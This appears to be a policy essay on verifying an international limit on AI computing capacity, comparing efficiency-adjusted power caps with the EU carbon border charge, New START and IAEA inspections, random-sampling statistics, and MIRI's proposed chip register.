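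Even so, some exporters will find the default cheaper than proving their actual emissions, because some of the costs of proof don't shrink with the size of the shipment. Clarissa Neder of the climate research group Sandbag calculates in *A guide to the EU CBAM* (2026) that this may be true for a Chinese exporter of flat steel that sells less than 550 tonnes to the EU in 2026, or less than 350 tonnes in 2034. The EU also exempts importers of 50 tonnes or less of covered goods a year, a threshold meant to keep 99 percent of the emissions subject to the charge.

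### A default factor for data centers

A power cap could use the same design. Every site would get a default factor, and an operator who wanted more megawatts could let inspectors check its chip inventory to prove that a lower factor applied. If an operator accepted the default, its site would need only a power meter.

The treaty should not set its default the way the EU does, though, because the average plus 30 percent would be too low. China's average is roughly 0.49 H100e per kilowatt, which would put the default at 0.64. The operator of a site full of NVL72s, at 1.24, would not declare its chips and would end up with nearly twice the agreed capacity. Only operators whose chips are less efficient than the default would declare them. To avoid this, the treaty would have to assume that every site runs the most efficient chip in use unless the operator proves otherwise.

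Take a treaty that aims at 124,000 H100e per site, with the NVL72's 1.24 as the default.

| Site | Power limit | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| NVL72s, no proof | 100 MW | 124,000 H100e |
| CloudMatrix, no proof | 100 MW | 52,000 H100e |
| CloudMatrix, proof for 100 MW of the hardware | 158 MW | 82,000 H100e |
| CloudMatrix, proof for all of it | 238 MW | 124,000 H100e |

Without proof, the Ascend user gets the same 100 MW as under an unadjusted cap. With full proof, it gets another 138 MW, enough for nearly 250 more CloudMatrix systems. The default is therefore less of a penalty than it may appear, because both sides start with equal megawatts under the treaty and the side with weaker chips can get more by providing proof.

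The third row assumes separate meters for the proven and unproven halls. The proven 100 MW counts as 52,000 H100e. That leaves 72,000 for the other halls, which may draw 58 MW at the default factor. An operator can keep some halls closed, but this reduces the total capacity it is allowed. If it left a tenth of its power unproven, it would be limited to 209 MW and 109,000 H100e, 12 percent short of the target. An Ascend user would have to open every hall to reach parity.

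Operators would also gain more from false proof than under a plain cap. An operator who obtained 238 MW by declaring only CloudMatrix systems, then used 30 percent of the power for NVL72s, would have about 175,000 H100e. The treaty could borrow the EU's penalty rule and return any site with a false declaration to the default. This operator would then have to switch off 138 MW, a heavy loss, but the penalty would deter only operators who expect inspectors to find the false entries.

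With a best-chip default, an operator would gain nothing by putting its Ascends in open sites and its Nvidia chips in closed ones, because the default would count the Nvidia chips at their full efficiency. Under the EU scheme, producers can reduce the charge by sorting their goods. Neder estimates that the annual charge on Chinese goods, once fully phased in, would be 1,385 million euros at China's average emissions but only 303 million if producers sent their cleanest goods to Europe. Chinese industry could achieve much of that reduction by changing which customers get which steel.

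This would also remove one problem with a national average, under which China would lose megawatts for every smuggled chip it declared. China could keep smuggled Blackwells in closed sites, where the default already assumes they are present, without admitting it owns them.

### Who carries the burden

Operators with the weakest chips have the strongest reason to open their inventories. If most of them are Chinese, the treaty will look as if it inspects China while only metering the United States. The EU's charge has drawn a similar complaint. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) says developing countries see the charge as unfair, mainly because the EU unilaterally applied its own carbon price to foreign goods. The report adds that access to capital and institutional capacity affect how well a country can respond.

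A treaty would at least have China's consent, and China could refuse inspections at any site without falling below equal megawatts. Some American operators would also want to prove a lower factor. A site full of H100s, at about 0.68 H100e per kilowatt, could have roughly 180 MW with proof instead of 100 MW without it. The two governments could also agree to open a minimum number of sites each, whatever their chips. Some of those inspections wouldn't be needed to calculate the limits, but that might be a minor drawback if Beijing could defend the treaty at home.

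Still, I would not dismiss the complaint on these grounds. Adjusting the cap was meant to offer China parity, but under this design China gets parity only by disclosing more information than its rival does. Chinese negotiators may reasonably ask for something in return.

### Keeping the default current

A default based on the most efficient chip has to rise whenever a more efficient one comes out. If Nvidia's claim that Rubin has 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt held for the treaty's unit, the default would rise from 1.24 to 6.7 H100e per kilowatt, and a site without proof would be limited to 18.5 MW. An operator with 100 MW of NVL72s, who had needed no proof before, would have to open its inventory or switch off more than four fifths of its chips. Each new generation of chips would push more operators to prove what they had, until few sites on either side kept their inventories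 closed.

If the treaty delayed the increase to protect them, the first operators to install Rubin could have 5.4 times the agreed capacity under the old default. The EU can update its defaults less often because the average steelworks is unlikely to become five times cleaner in two years. The Commission has to revise its default values and mark-ups by December 2027, two years after it adopted them.

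One compromise is to set each country's default at the best chip known to be there in quantity. China's would stay at Blackwell's level while Rubin was absent, so Chinese operators would have little to fear from an American product launch. But somebody would have to watch for Rubin chips entering China, and the default would be too low until they found them. The parties could shorten that period by agreeing to raise the default as soon as either side's customs or sales records showed a large shipment.

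### Secrecy

Governments may regard a site's chip mix as a state secret, because it shows how much computing power a military or a leading AI company has and which foreign suppliers it depends on. Both sides would probably reject a public register of declarations.

The declarations could go only to an inspectorate, which would publish just each site's power limit. The EU does something like this for industrial data. Its registry is mostly confidential, its officials have a duty of professional secrecy, and plant operators can keep even their names and locations from the public. A published limit would still reveal the site's factor, since anyone who knows the formula can calculate the factor of 0.52 from the 238 MW limit. Publishing only a national total would reveal less.

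Legal secrecy may not reassure a rival state, which would worry about the inspectorate's own staff. But governments have made comparable disclosures before. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker cautions that states may accept less intrusion for AI because they have given its dangers a lower priority than those of nuclear weapons.

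China could begin by opening its sites with Nvidia H20s, which would reveal the least. The United States already knows the H20's specifications, and opening these sites would disclose little about Huawei. The H20 delivers only 0.19 H100e per kilowatt. By the rough count in the national estimate, China's H20s draw 1,180 MW. They would count as 1.46 million H100e at the default factor, but as 224,000 if China proved which chips they were. Opening these sites would free up more of China's allowance than opening every site with Ascend 910Cs.

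### Checking declarations against production records

Inspectors can test part of a declaration without entering the building. In the example of the false declaration, the operator claims to have 54 CloudMatrix systems, containing 20,736 Ascend chips, that are not there. If all declarations had to list serial numbers, the inspectorate could compare them with Huawei's production records. It would notice chips that Huawei never made or that two sites claimed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for data centers because few companies make chips and inspectors can monitor the supply chain.

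The comparison has to use the company's own records. Outside estimates of Huawei's output differ by far more than 20,736 chips, so they could not be used to detect a fraud of that size.

Even perfect ownership records don't show which chips are installed in a data center. The operator may own the 20,736 Ascends but have moved them to a warehouse to make room for the NVL72s. The Ascends' serial numbers would be genuine and appear only once. The NVL72s might show up as missing in Nvidia's records, but smuggled chips have already passed through buyers who hide where they went. Staff could reveal the swap, since many technicians would know about 207 new racks. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs one of the few methods ready to use, but warn that their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Otherwise, someone has to check in person whether the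 declared machines are in the declared rows.

### Where the carbon comparison fails

The EU can enforce its carbon charge because it controls its own border. It can refuse entry to goods from an importer without authorisation, and it collects the money from companies within its jurisdiction. It can also change the rules without asking exporters. On 1 December 2026 the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 more products, according to Silva (2026), in *EUROMETAL welcomes CBAM downstream extension but calls for further action*. An inspectorate for AI chips could not control entry to a market or change the rules on its own. If China rejected a new default factor, the United States could protest or leave the treaty, but it could not enforce the factor by stopping Chinese computing at a border.

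Errors are also harder to correct under a power cap than under the EU carbon charge. When a steel importer pays too little, the EU can bill it later and add a penalty, and the delay hardly affects the climate. If a state secretly had twice its agreed computing capacity for six months, it might have already trained a model, and a later payment would not undo that.

Emissions add up over a year, so a verifier who arrives afterwards can still check a plant's records of fuel, materials and output against one another. Computing capacity, however, is measured at a given moment. An operator could replace the NVL72s with CloudMatrix systems the week before an inspection, and neither the racks nor the previous months' electricity records would show the change.

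## Spot checks: New START inspections and random sampling

Inspectors have to enter the hall to find a swapped rack, but they don't have to examine every rack. They can do a spot check, which covers only a randomly chosen part of the equipment. If the operator can't predict which racks will be chosen, inspectors can learn a good deal about thousands of racks by examining a few dozen. Nuclear inspectors have used spot checks for decades, for example under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until February 2026.

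### Declarations and visits under New START

New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, carrying 1,550 warheads. It also limited each side to 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains that the negotiators added this second limit to prevent either side from stockpiling launchers that it could deploy quickly after leaving the treaty. A power cap that leaves out idle chips would allow similar stockpiling.

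An earlier treaty, START, counted every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, even if a particular missile carried fewer. That rule resembles a default factor, because it requires no proof and overstates the total for a party that has less than the assumed amount. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, so inspectors had to check them. It kept a fixed number only for bombers, one warhead each, because neither side kept them loaded from day to day.

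The two governments gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier and recorded each one's status in a running database. They also exchanged lists of how many warheads each deployed missile carried. If one side took a missile out of its launcher, even for maintenance, it had five days to notify the other. Each side also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so the other had time to watch by satellite.

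Each side could make 18 inspections a year to test these declarations. Ten were Type One, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two, at places with only non-deployed ones. By October of the treaty's second year, the United States had made 14 inspections and Russia 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, a State Department table. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says American inspectors had to cover only 35 Russian sites, compared with 70 sites in four countries under START. The United States could therefore inspect a typical Russian site about once every two years.

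According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors on a Type One visit chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. If the host said that an object on the missile was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

One missile per visit is a very small sample, but the treaty's supporters did not expect inspections to catch every extra warhead. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* claims that data exchanges, identifiers and periodic visits would together detect any militarily significant breach by Russia's mobile missile forces. A power cap could have the same aim, since a handful of undeclared Nvidia racks would not decide who leads in AI.

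### After the inspections stopped

Defense News' *US accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms control treaty* (2023) recounts that both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Inspections never resumed. Russia later refused to let American inspectors return, and in January 2023 the State Department told Congress it could not certify Russian compliance. The next month, President Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Russian officials said they would keep to the limits but stop exchanging data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the Kremlin had offered to observe the limits for one more year, without verification.

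By January 2025, the State Department could say only that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines, but they cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile's nose cone. An adjusted cap without inspections would leave a similar doubt, because outsiders could estimate a site's megawatts but not check its chips.

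Refusing inspections would bring a larger penalty under an adjusted cap, though. Russia kept the same warhead limit after it shut inspectors out, but a data center that did so could return to the default factor, which would cut the Ascend site in the earlier example from 238 MW to 100 MW. If this rule took effect immediately, it would also punish honest operators when a pandemic stopped inspections. The parties would probably want a grace period of some months, and a dishonest operator could use those months to install other chips.

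### How nuclear inspectors use random samples

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert material from their civil nuclear programmes to weapons. Each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. At a facility, inspectors compare the operator's list with what is there, and they can measure a random sample of items instead of all of them. The sample size depends on how large a diversion they need to detect, which the agency calls a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

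Suppose a facility lists 250 items, the number Baker assumes for an average inventory, and a thief would have to empty 25 of them to divert a significant quantity. Inspectors who checked 27 items at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty item. The thief might instead take a little material from every item, so inspectors also have to measure some items precisely. The equivalent in a data center would be replacing a few servers in each rack, which inspectors could easily miss if they only glanced through the rack doors.

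According to Baker, the IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year and annually verifies the full physical inventory at the majority of roughly 700 facilities. Verifying the inventory of a large plant can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks.

Baker found no known case of a country diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. The known failures involved secret facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency began investigating such sites mainly because of tips from intelligence services. This record is encouraging for checks on declared data centers, but a random sample of declared sites can't include an undeclared one.

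### Finding a false declaration

Suppose that an operator declares every rack at a site and that a fraction f of the entries is false. A randomly chosen rack is genuine with probability 1 − f. If the inspectors choose n racks, the chance that all of them are genuine is about (1 − f)^n, so

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

For a 95 percent chance of detection, (1 − f)^n must be no more than 0.05. Solving for n gives

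n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

If 5 percent of the racks are false, n = −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the inspectors need to check 59.

The table shows how much an operator could gain from false declarations of different sizes, if the false racks draw the same power as the declared ones and do 2.3 times as much computing.

| Racks falsely declared | Extra computing capacity | Racks to check for a 95% chance of detection |
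|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 299 |
| 5% | 6.5% | 59 |
| 10% | 13% | 29 |
| 30% | 39% | 9 |

Larger frauds are much easier to find. The operator in the earlier example declared 179 CloudMatrix systems but had only 125, and used the power for the other 54 to run Nvidia racks. Inspectors who asked to see nine randomly chosen systems would have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one that was missing.

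The number of racks inspectors need to check hardly depends on the size of the site. The 179 systems would have 2,148 racks of chips, and 59 is under 3 percent of them. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has enough IT power for about 6,500 NVL72 racks, and 59 is under 1 percent of those. For very small sites, the formula can greatly overstate the number of checks needed because it doesn't account for inspectors never checking the same rack twice. If a hall had 40 racks and two were false, inspectors would need to check 31 rather than 59.

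These results hold only if inspectors recognise every false rack they see. If they recognised only half, they would need 119 checks instead of 59. Inspectors must also choose racks at random, and the checks must be independent. Operators usually install racks of one kind together, so inspectors learn little more from checking a whole row than from checking a single rack. The operator also has to commit to the list before the inspectors draw their numbers, or it could correct the entries they chose.

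Sampling a whole country is harder because inspectors have to travel. In China's stock of roughly 4.8 million chips, a random sample of about 690 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 20,736 missing Ascends. But those 690 chips could be in hundreds of buildings. Inspectors with a quota of 18 visits a year would have to choose sites first, then racks within them. If the treaty covered 100 sites and one was cheating, inspectors who visited 18 different sites would have only an 18 percent chance of visiting the cheating one, however well they sampled the racks inside.

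Baker made a similar calculation for the whole world. If there were 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed at the time, and a violation required 100,000 of them, inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting it. If a violation required only 10,000 chips, they would have to examine about 580,000 a year. Baker estimates that the IAEA examines roughly 140,000 items a year, so the smaller number is well within what states already accept, and the larger is about four times the IAEA's total.

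### Estimating the average without a list of chips

Inspectors could also use a sample to estimate a site's efficiency factor directly. The operator would then have to declare only each rack's location and power draw, and the inspectors would identify the chip models themselves.

Take a site where half the racks are of one type and half of another, all drawing the same power, with a 2.3-fold gap in efficiency. Counting the less efficient type as 1, the average is (1 + 2.3) / 2 = 1.65. Each rack is 0.65 above or below this, so the standard deviation is 0.65, or 39.4 percent of the average. The error of a sample's average shrinks with the square root of n, and 95 percent of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. For a margin of 5 percent,

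1.96 × 0.394 / √n = 0.05

which gives n = (1.96 × 0.394 / 0.05)² ≈ 240.

This number also barely depends on the size of the site. Corrected for sampling without repetition, it is about 233 for a site with 10,000 racks and 193 for one with 1,000. It depends a little more on the mix of racks, and is highest, at about 280 checks, when about 30 percent of the racks are of the efficient type. Since inspectors wouldn't know the mix beforehand, 280 is the safer number to plan for.

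Estimating an average takes more checks than catching a false declaration. One false rack disproves a declaration, but an average requires enough racks for chance differences between samples to even out. At the half-and-half site, a margin of error of 10 percent requires checking about 60 racks, and a margin of 2 percent requires about 1,500. The treaty could let each operator choose its margin and set the site's factor at the top of it. An operator that allowed few checks would then get fewer megawatts, and an operator that wanted more megawatts could admit the inspectors for longer.

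An NVL72 rack draws about four times as much power as a CloudMatrix rack, so a site that divided its power equally between the two types would have about four CloudMatrix racks for each NVL72. A plain average over randomly chosen racks would come to about 0.66 H100e per kilowatt, when the true factor is 0.88. Inspectors can avoid this error by choosing racks with probability proportional to their power draw. They could, for example, number every kilowatt at the site, draw numbers at random and visit the racks that use those kilowatts.

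An estimate of this kind comes closest to correcting a power cap for efficiency without a chip inventory, but it would still require a complete list of racks. The inspectors would open only a random sample of them, but they would need the right to open any rack, and the operator would have to be willing to allow it.

### What inspectors have to establish at a rack

At each rack, an inspector needs to know which chip model it holds, how many chips there are, whether they are genuine and whether they are in use.

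An inspector can easily count the chips in a rack by pulling out the server trays. An NVL72 rack should have 72 chips and a CloudMatrix rack 32. With the trays out, it should also be hard to mistake one system for the other. A determined operator would more likely put Nvidia chips into ordinary servers with Huawei labels, and the inspector would then have to look under the heat sinks to identify the chips.

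Serial numbers are useful mainly because inspectors can compare them with a list. Wasil and colleagues propose that AI chips carry unique identifiers, which inspectors would catalogue and match to the declared inventory. Inspectors would also confirm that the site uses only approved chip models and look for signs of tampering. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose that countries count and register their chips, and that inspectors then confirm that a random sample of them is present. They rate checks of chip identity and number as highly feasible within a year.

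A printed serial number is easy to copy. A secret key inside the chip would be a better identifier, because inspectors could test for a response that only that chip can produce. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could withstand an attack by a government. Anyone who extracted the key could use it to make another chip pass the test. An operator might not need to extract the key if the real chip could send its response over a network from a warehouse, so inspectors should disconnect a rack from the network before testing its chips.

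Inspectors could also take a few randomly chosen boards to a joint laboratory and X-ray them. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design as an open research problem, but they are concerned with small, deliberately hidden changes to the circuits. Telling an Ascend from a Blackwell requires much less detail, and the size and arrangement of the silicon dies would probably be enough.

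A test workload can disprove a declaration but not confirm it, because an operator can slow a chip down on purpose. For example, if a chip declared as an Ascend 910C runs 8-bit floating-point work at twice its 16-bit speed, it is not a 910C.

To find out whether a rack is in use, inspectors need its past power readings as well as the current one, because an operator could keep genuine Ascend racks switched off and start them when inspectors arrive. Sealed meters would record how much power each rack had drawn before the operator knew of the visit. Low readings would not prove cheating, because honest operators have idle chips too, but they would give inspectors reason to look for another use of the power.

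### Protecting secrets

An inspector checking hardware does not need to see an AI model, its training data or the code that runs it, so spot checks for an adjusted cap are much less intrusive than inspections of what an AI developer is doing, which are the main concern of Baker and colleagues. Before the inspectors approach, the operator could move its work off the racks selected for inspection and onto others, then erase the selected racks' memory and disconnect them.

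New START's practice of covering warheads would only partly suit chip inspections. Its inspectors needed only to count the warheads, which they could do with the covers on, but chip inspectors also need to identify the chip model. The operator could still cover the cables, switches and storage, which might reveal how it builds large clusters. Wasil and colleagues suggest similarly limited access, in which inspectors see enough to detect a violation without learning exactly what the operator is working on.

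Serial numbers may be the most sensitive information for China. If inspectors recorded the number of a smuggled Nvidia chip, American investigators could use it to find out who had bought the chip from Nvidia and passed it on. An operator might therefore prefer to hand over each entry on its list in a scrambled form that inspectors cannot read and the operator cannot later change. It would then reveal only the entries the inspectors chose. But the inspectorate could no longer compare all the serial numbers and notice that two sites had claimed the same chip.

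Spot checks would interrupt little computing. If checking each of the 59 racks stopped a whole CloudMatrix system for a day, the site with 179 systems would lose less than 0.1% of its annual computing. Baker makes a similarly cautious assumption, that examining one chip takes 100 out of use for a day, and still finds costs within about a factor of three of the costs of IAEA inspections. States may object more to the presence of foreign inspectors than to the lost computing, but the United States and Russia accepted foreign inspectors at their nuclear bases.

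### Hidden racks and changes between visits

Suppose the operator in the earlier example had kept all 179 CloudMatrix systems in place, switched off 54 of them and put its 207 NVL72s in a locked room. Inspectors who chose racks from the declared list would find the listed chips every time.

Baker describes separate inspections that could find such undeclared equipment, presenting them as one possible design rather than a policy recommendation. Inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms and check the identifiers of some they picked on the spot rather than from the list. They would also check rooms that supposedly hold no chips, compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and watch the exits so that nobody could move equipment before they reached it. The 207 NVL72s would draw 30 MW, which would require large power cables that inspectors could also trace.

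Short notice helps against operators who physically swap their racks before an inspection. An operator that had removed the 54 CloudMatrix systems would have to take out 207 Nvidia racks and bring back 864 Huawei racks to restore its declared layout, which would take three weeks at 50 racks a day. But a day's notice doesn't help against the operator with the locked room, who only needs to switch one set of machines off and the other on.

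An operator could also claim that the requested chips had left the site the day before. Baker notes that a treaty could prevent this by requiring data centers to keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them. Inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on the racks they had checked, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. But technicians have to open racks to replace failed parts, so many seals would be broken for innocent reasons.

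The remaining protection is the chance that inspectors visit during a violation. If visits come at random times and average v a year, the chance of at least one during a violation lasting t years is 1 − e^(−vt). For a six-month violation, two visits a year give a 63 percent chance and four give 86 percent. New START's rate of about one visit per site every two years would give only 23 percent. Wasil and colleagues would add challenge inspections, which a party can demand at short notice if it suspects a particular site, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Without suspicions to narrow the search, a treaty covering 100 data centers would need about 400 visits a year to reach 86 percent. The IAEA makes about seven times as many, but New START allowed each side only 18 a year.

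## Counting chips directly: MIRI's draft agreement and what power adds

A spot check tests a list that the operator has supplied. A treaty could instead have inspectors build the list themselves and follow every chip from the factory until its destruction. Computing capacity would then come straight from the count:

C = N₁h₁ + N₂h₂ + …

These are the chip counts and H100e ratings from the fleet-average factor, but neither power nor efficiency appears in the sum.

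Four researchers at MIRI worked out such a system in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025. They want to stop everyone from building AI far more capable than humans, and their draft agreement would count chips to enforce a ban on large training runs. It therefore requires more than a treaty to give the United States and China equal computing capacity would, but it gives a good idea of what a full inventory involves.

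### What goes on the register

The draft covers any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100e that is in one place or on a fast network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, while a single CloudMatrix 384 or NVL72 is far above the line. The researchers chose the number to fit their limits on training. At 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization, 16 H100s perform

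16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At that rate, they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, above which training needs approval, and two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴.

In April 2026 MIRI added a second test, which it explains in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). A set of chips now also counts if it has more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This makes no difference for Nvidia B200s, which exceed both thresholds at seven chips. Ascend 910Cs have a lot of memory for their speed, so a set of them now counts at 11 chips instead of the 22 needed under the original test. Even a treaty that counts chips has to decide how to compare different models, and MIRI's memory test puts a greater burden on Huawei's customers.

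Each government would have 120 days to find all the chips above the threshold, bring them into declared facilities and hand over a register. For every set of chips, the register would give the location, model, quantity, serial numbers where available, and connections between chips. Governments would have to update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer, which the treaty's technical body would have to approve. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors oversee its destruction. That rule would address a weakness of the fleet-average factor, which becomes inaccurate when operators retire their least efficient chips without telling anyone.

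Large data centers could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

### Building the inventory

The count would start with a law requiring owners to report their chips. Inspectors would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Baker and colleagues suggest also using other suppliers' records, since data centers need many specialized components besides chips.

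Sales records show who received a chip, which may not be who has it now. American export controls already have this problem. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that export filings give cumulative shipments, not the current stock at a site. The US government does require inventory logs and half-yearly reports from "Data Center Validated End Users", a class of operators it has approved in advance. MIRI's draft agreement would extend similar duties to nearly everyone with a large number of AI chips.

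New chips are easier to count because they come from few factories. Inspectors would monitor the production of processors and memory, then testing, packaging and server assembly. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a chip registry as feasible in the near term and compares it to how states account for nuclear material.

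Once the chips are installed, inspectors have to know whether any are removed. The MIRI researchers cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors outside certain factories weigh, and in some cases X-ray, departing vehicles large enough to hold a missile. A server fits into a much smaller vehicle, so guards at a data center would have far more vehicles to check. Cameras in the halls would help, and Baker and colleagues note that data centers already have them for ordinary security.

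| Source | What it tells inspectors | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' reports | Location, model and number of chips | A reporting law in each country |
| Sales records | Who bought chips in recent years | Company books, or samples from them |
| Factory monitoring | How many new chips exist | A continuing presence at chip, memory and packaging plants |
| Site visits | Whether the declared chips are there | Entry to every facility above the threshold |
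| Cameras and exit checks | Whether chips leave | Permanent equipment at data centers |

This is far more access than New START's 18 visits a year. It would also take time to set up. Under the expected timeline in an appendix to the draft, inspectors would begin monitoring sites above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters, although the treaty text sets the 120-day deadline for all of them.

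A treaty about parity could ignore most small clusters, because a site with 1,000 H100e has less than a thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Existing chips are a larger difficulty, because nobody tracked them from the factory. The MIRI researchers think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the first register could easily miss many of them.

### The argument for tracking chips instead of data centers

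Inspectors could also look for data centers and count only the chips they find inside. In an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue against relying on this, mainly because of distributed training, in which several data centers train one AI model together. A government might split a prohibited training run that needs 100,000 H100s across 20 sites with 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart think this may become practical, and that a state intent on cheating would accept an extra cost of 30 percent.

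They estimate that a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. That load doesn't stand out, since about 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 MW of capacity, by the estimate they use. Most data centers have no AI chips. Some run classified government networks, and their owners would resist a visit that had nothing to do with AI.

Efficiency gains make the search harder every year. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or about 4.1 over three years. Computing capacity that needs 6 MW today would need about 1.5 MW in three years. Partly for this reason, MIRI's draft would also ban research into more efficient AI chips.

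The strength of the argument depends on what the treaty prohibits. With the same assumptions about precision and utilization as before, a site with 10,000 H100e would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day, so a single missed building could defeat the ban. The same site would need more than three years to reach the 10²⁷ operations that Aguirre would allow. It has about 1 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, so a treaty meant to keep two countries roughly level could survive missing a few such sites, but not a hundred.

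Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers. They accept that looking for data centers alone might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

### The case for watching power

Wasil and colleagues give energy monitoring a larger role, mainly because a government can attempt it without the permission an inventory requires at every step. They don't expect any one method to be reliable, so they would combine several to cover some of each other's gaps.

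The best public evidence for detection from outside is Clymer's image classifier, which worked only above 10 MW and on sites that nobody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that unconcealed facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e, which they equate to 10 MW. They would not rule out that a state actively hiding its sites could keep one of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e secret.

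The amount of computing capacity that a given amount of power supports also grows as chips improve. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100e is just large enough for a satellite to detect today. If efficiency keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, a site drawing the same power in three years would have about 41,000 H100e and be no easier to detect.

The MIRI researchers' ratings reflect these limits. For checking another country's declarations, they consider electricity monitoring very useful at 10,000 H100e and above, and give it no role at 1,000 or below. They rate supply chain tracking as very useful down to 16 H100e.

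### Uses of power once the chips are counted

Even a good register covers only the chips somebody declared or traced, so analysts would still need to look for undeclared sites. Power demand limits how many chips a violator can run in one place without being conspicuous. At the 1.47 kW per chip that CoreWeave's figures imply, 100,000 H100s need 147 MW. Their owner would have to spread them across at least 15 buildings to keep each one below 10 MW. Each building would need technicians, suppliers and a grid connection, which would give insiders and investigators more chances to notice the violation.

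After finding a large electrical load, analysts still have to establish whether it powers AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, while Epoch AI's public catalogue, *AI Data Centers*, covered 75 sites in August 2026. Many of the uncatalogued sites have no AI chips, but some do. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that obscure sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI computing. A register would shorten the search, because analysts could cross off every declared site and ask for visits to the rest. The MIRI researchers would consider sending inspectors to all aluminium smelters, which use about as much electricity as large data centers.

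This search would matter most when the treaty begins. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if inspectors tracked all new chips from the factory, no more chips could reach hidden sites afterwards.

Power readings can also show whether a declared total is plausible. Wasil and colleagues mention a precedent from economics, where researchers compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth figures were too high. If China declared a stock of AI chips matching the rough count, those chips would need about 3,510 MW of IT power at full load. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says that a facility's total power is typically about 1.3 times its IT power, so the declared sites should draw no more than about 4,560 MW from the grid. If they drew 6,000 MW, total power would be about 1.7 times the declared chips' IT power, and China would need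 to explain the difference.

The comparison is coarse. If the overhead could be anywhere from 1.14 to 1.43, the expected total would range from about 4,000 to 5,020 MW. A discrepancy of several hundred megawatts could go unnoticed within that range, and 500 MW corresponds to 620,000 H100e at the NVL72's efficiency. Meters on the IT equipment would remove most of the uncertainty about overhead. They would not show how much work the chips did, since Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) find in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone constrain the amount of computation only weakly, even when the chip model is known.

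An unexpectedly low power reading can also help inspectors detect missing chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, who allegedly staged an inspection with non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped to China. The replicas had the makers' labels and serial-number stickers, but they would not have drawn power like real servers. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s and 3,000 of them are replicas, the other 7,000 draw 10.3 MW at full load, compared with the 14.7 MW expected from all 10,000. Power can also be low for innocent reasons, so inspectors would have to ask the operator to run everything at once, a test that an honest operator would want to pass.

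Power measurements are most useful for checking that a facility is off. MIRI's draft requires operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors must then keep confirming that the chips are off. In the identity C = P × ē, capacity in use is zero when P is zero, whatever the value of ē, so no one has to know which chips are inside or agree on how to rate them.

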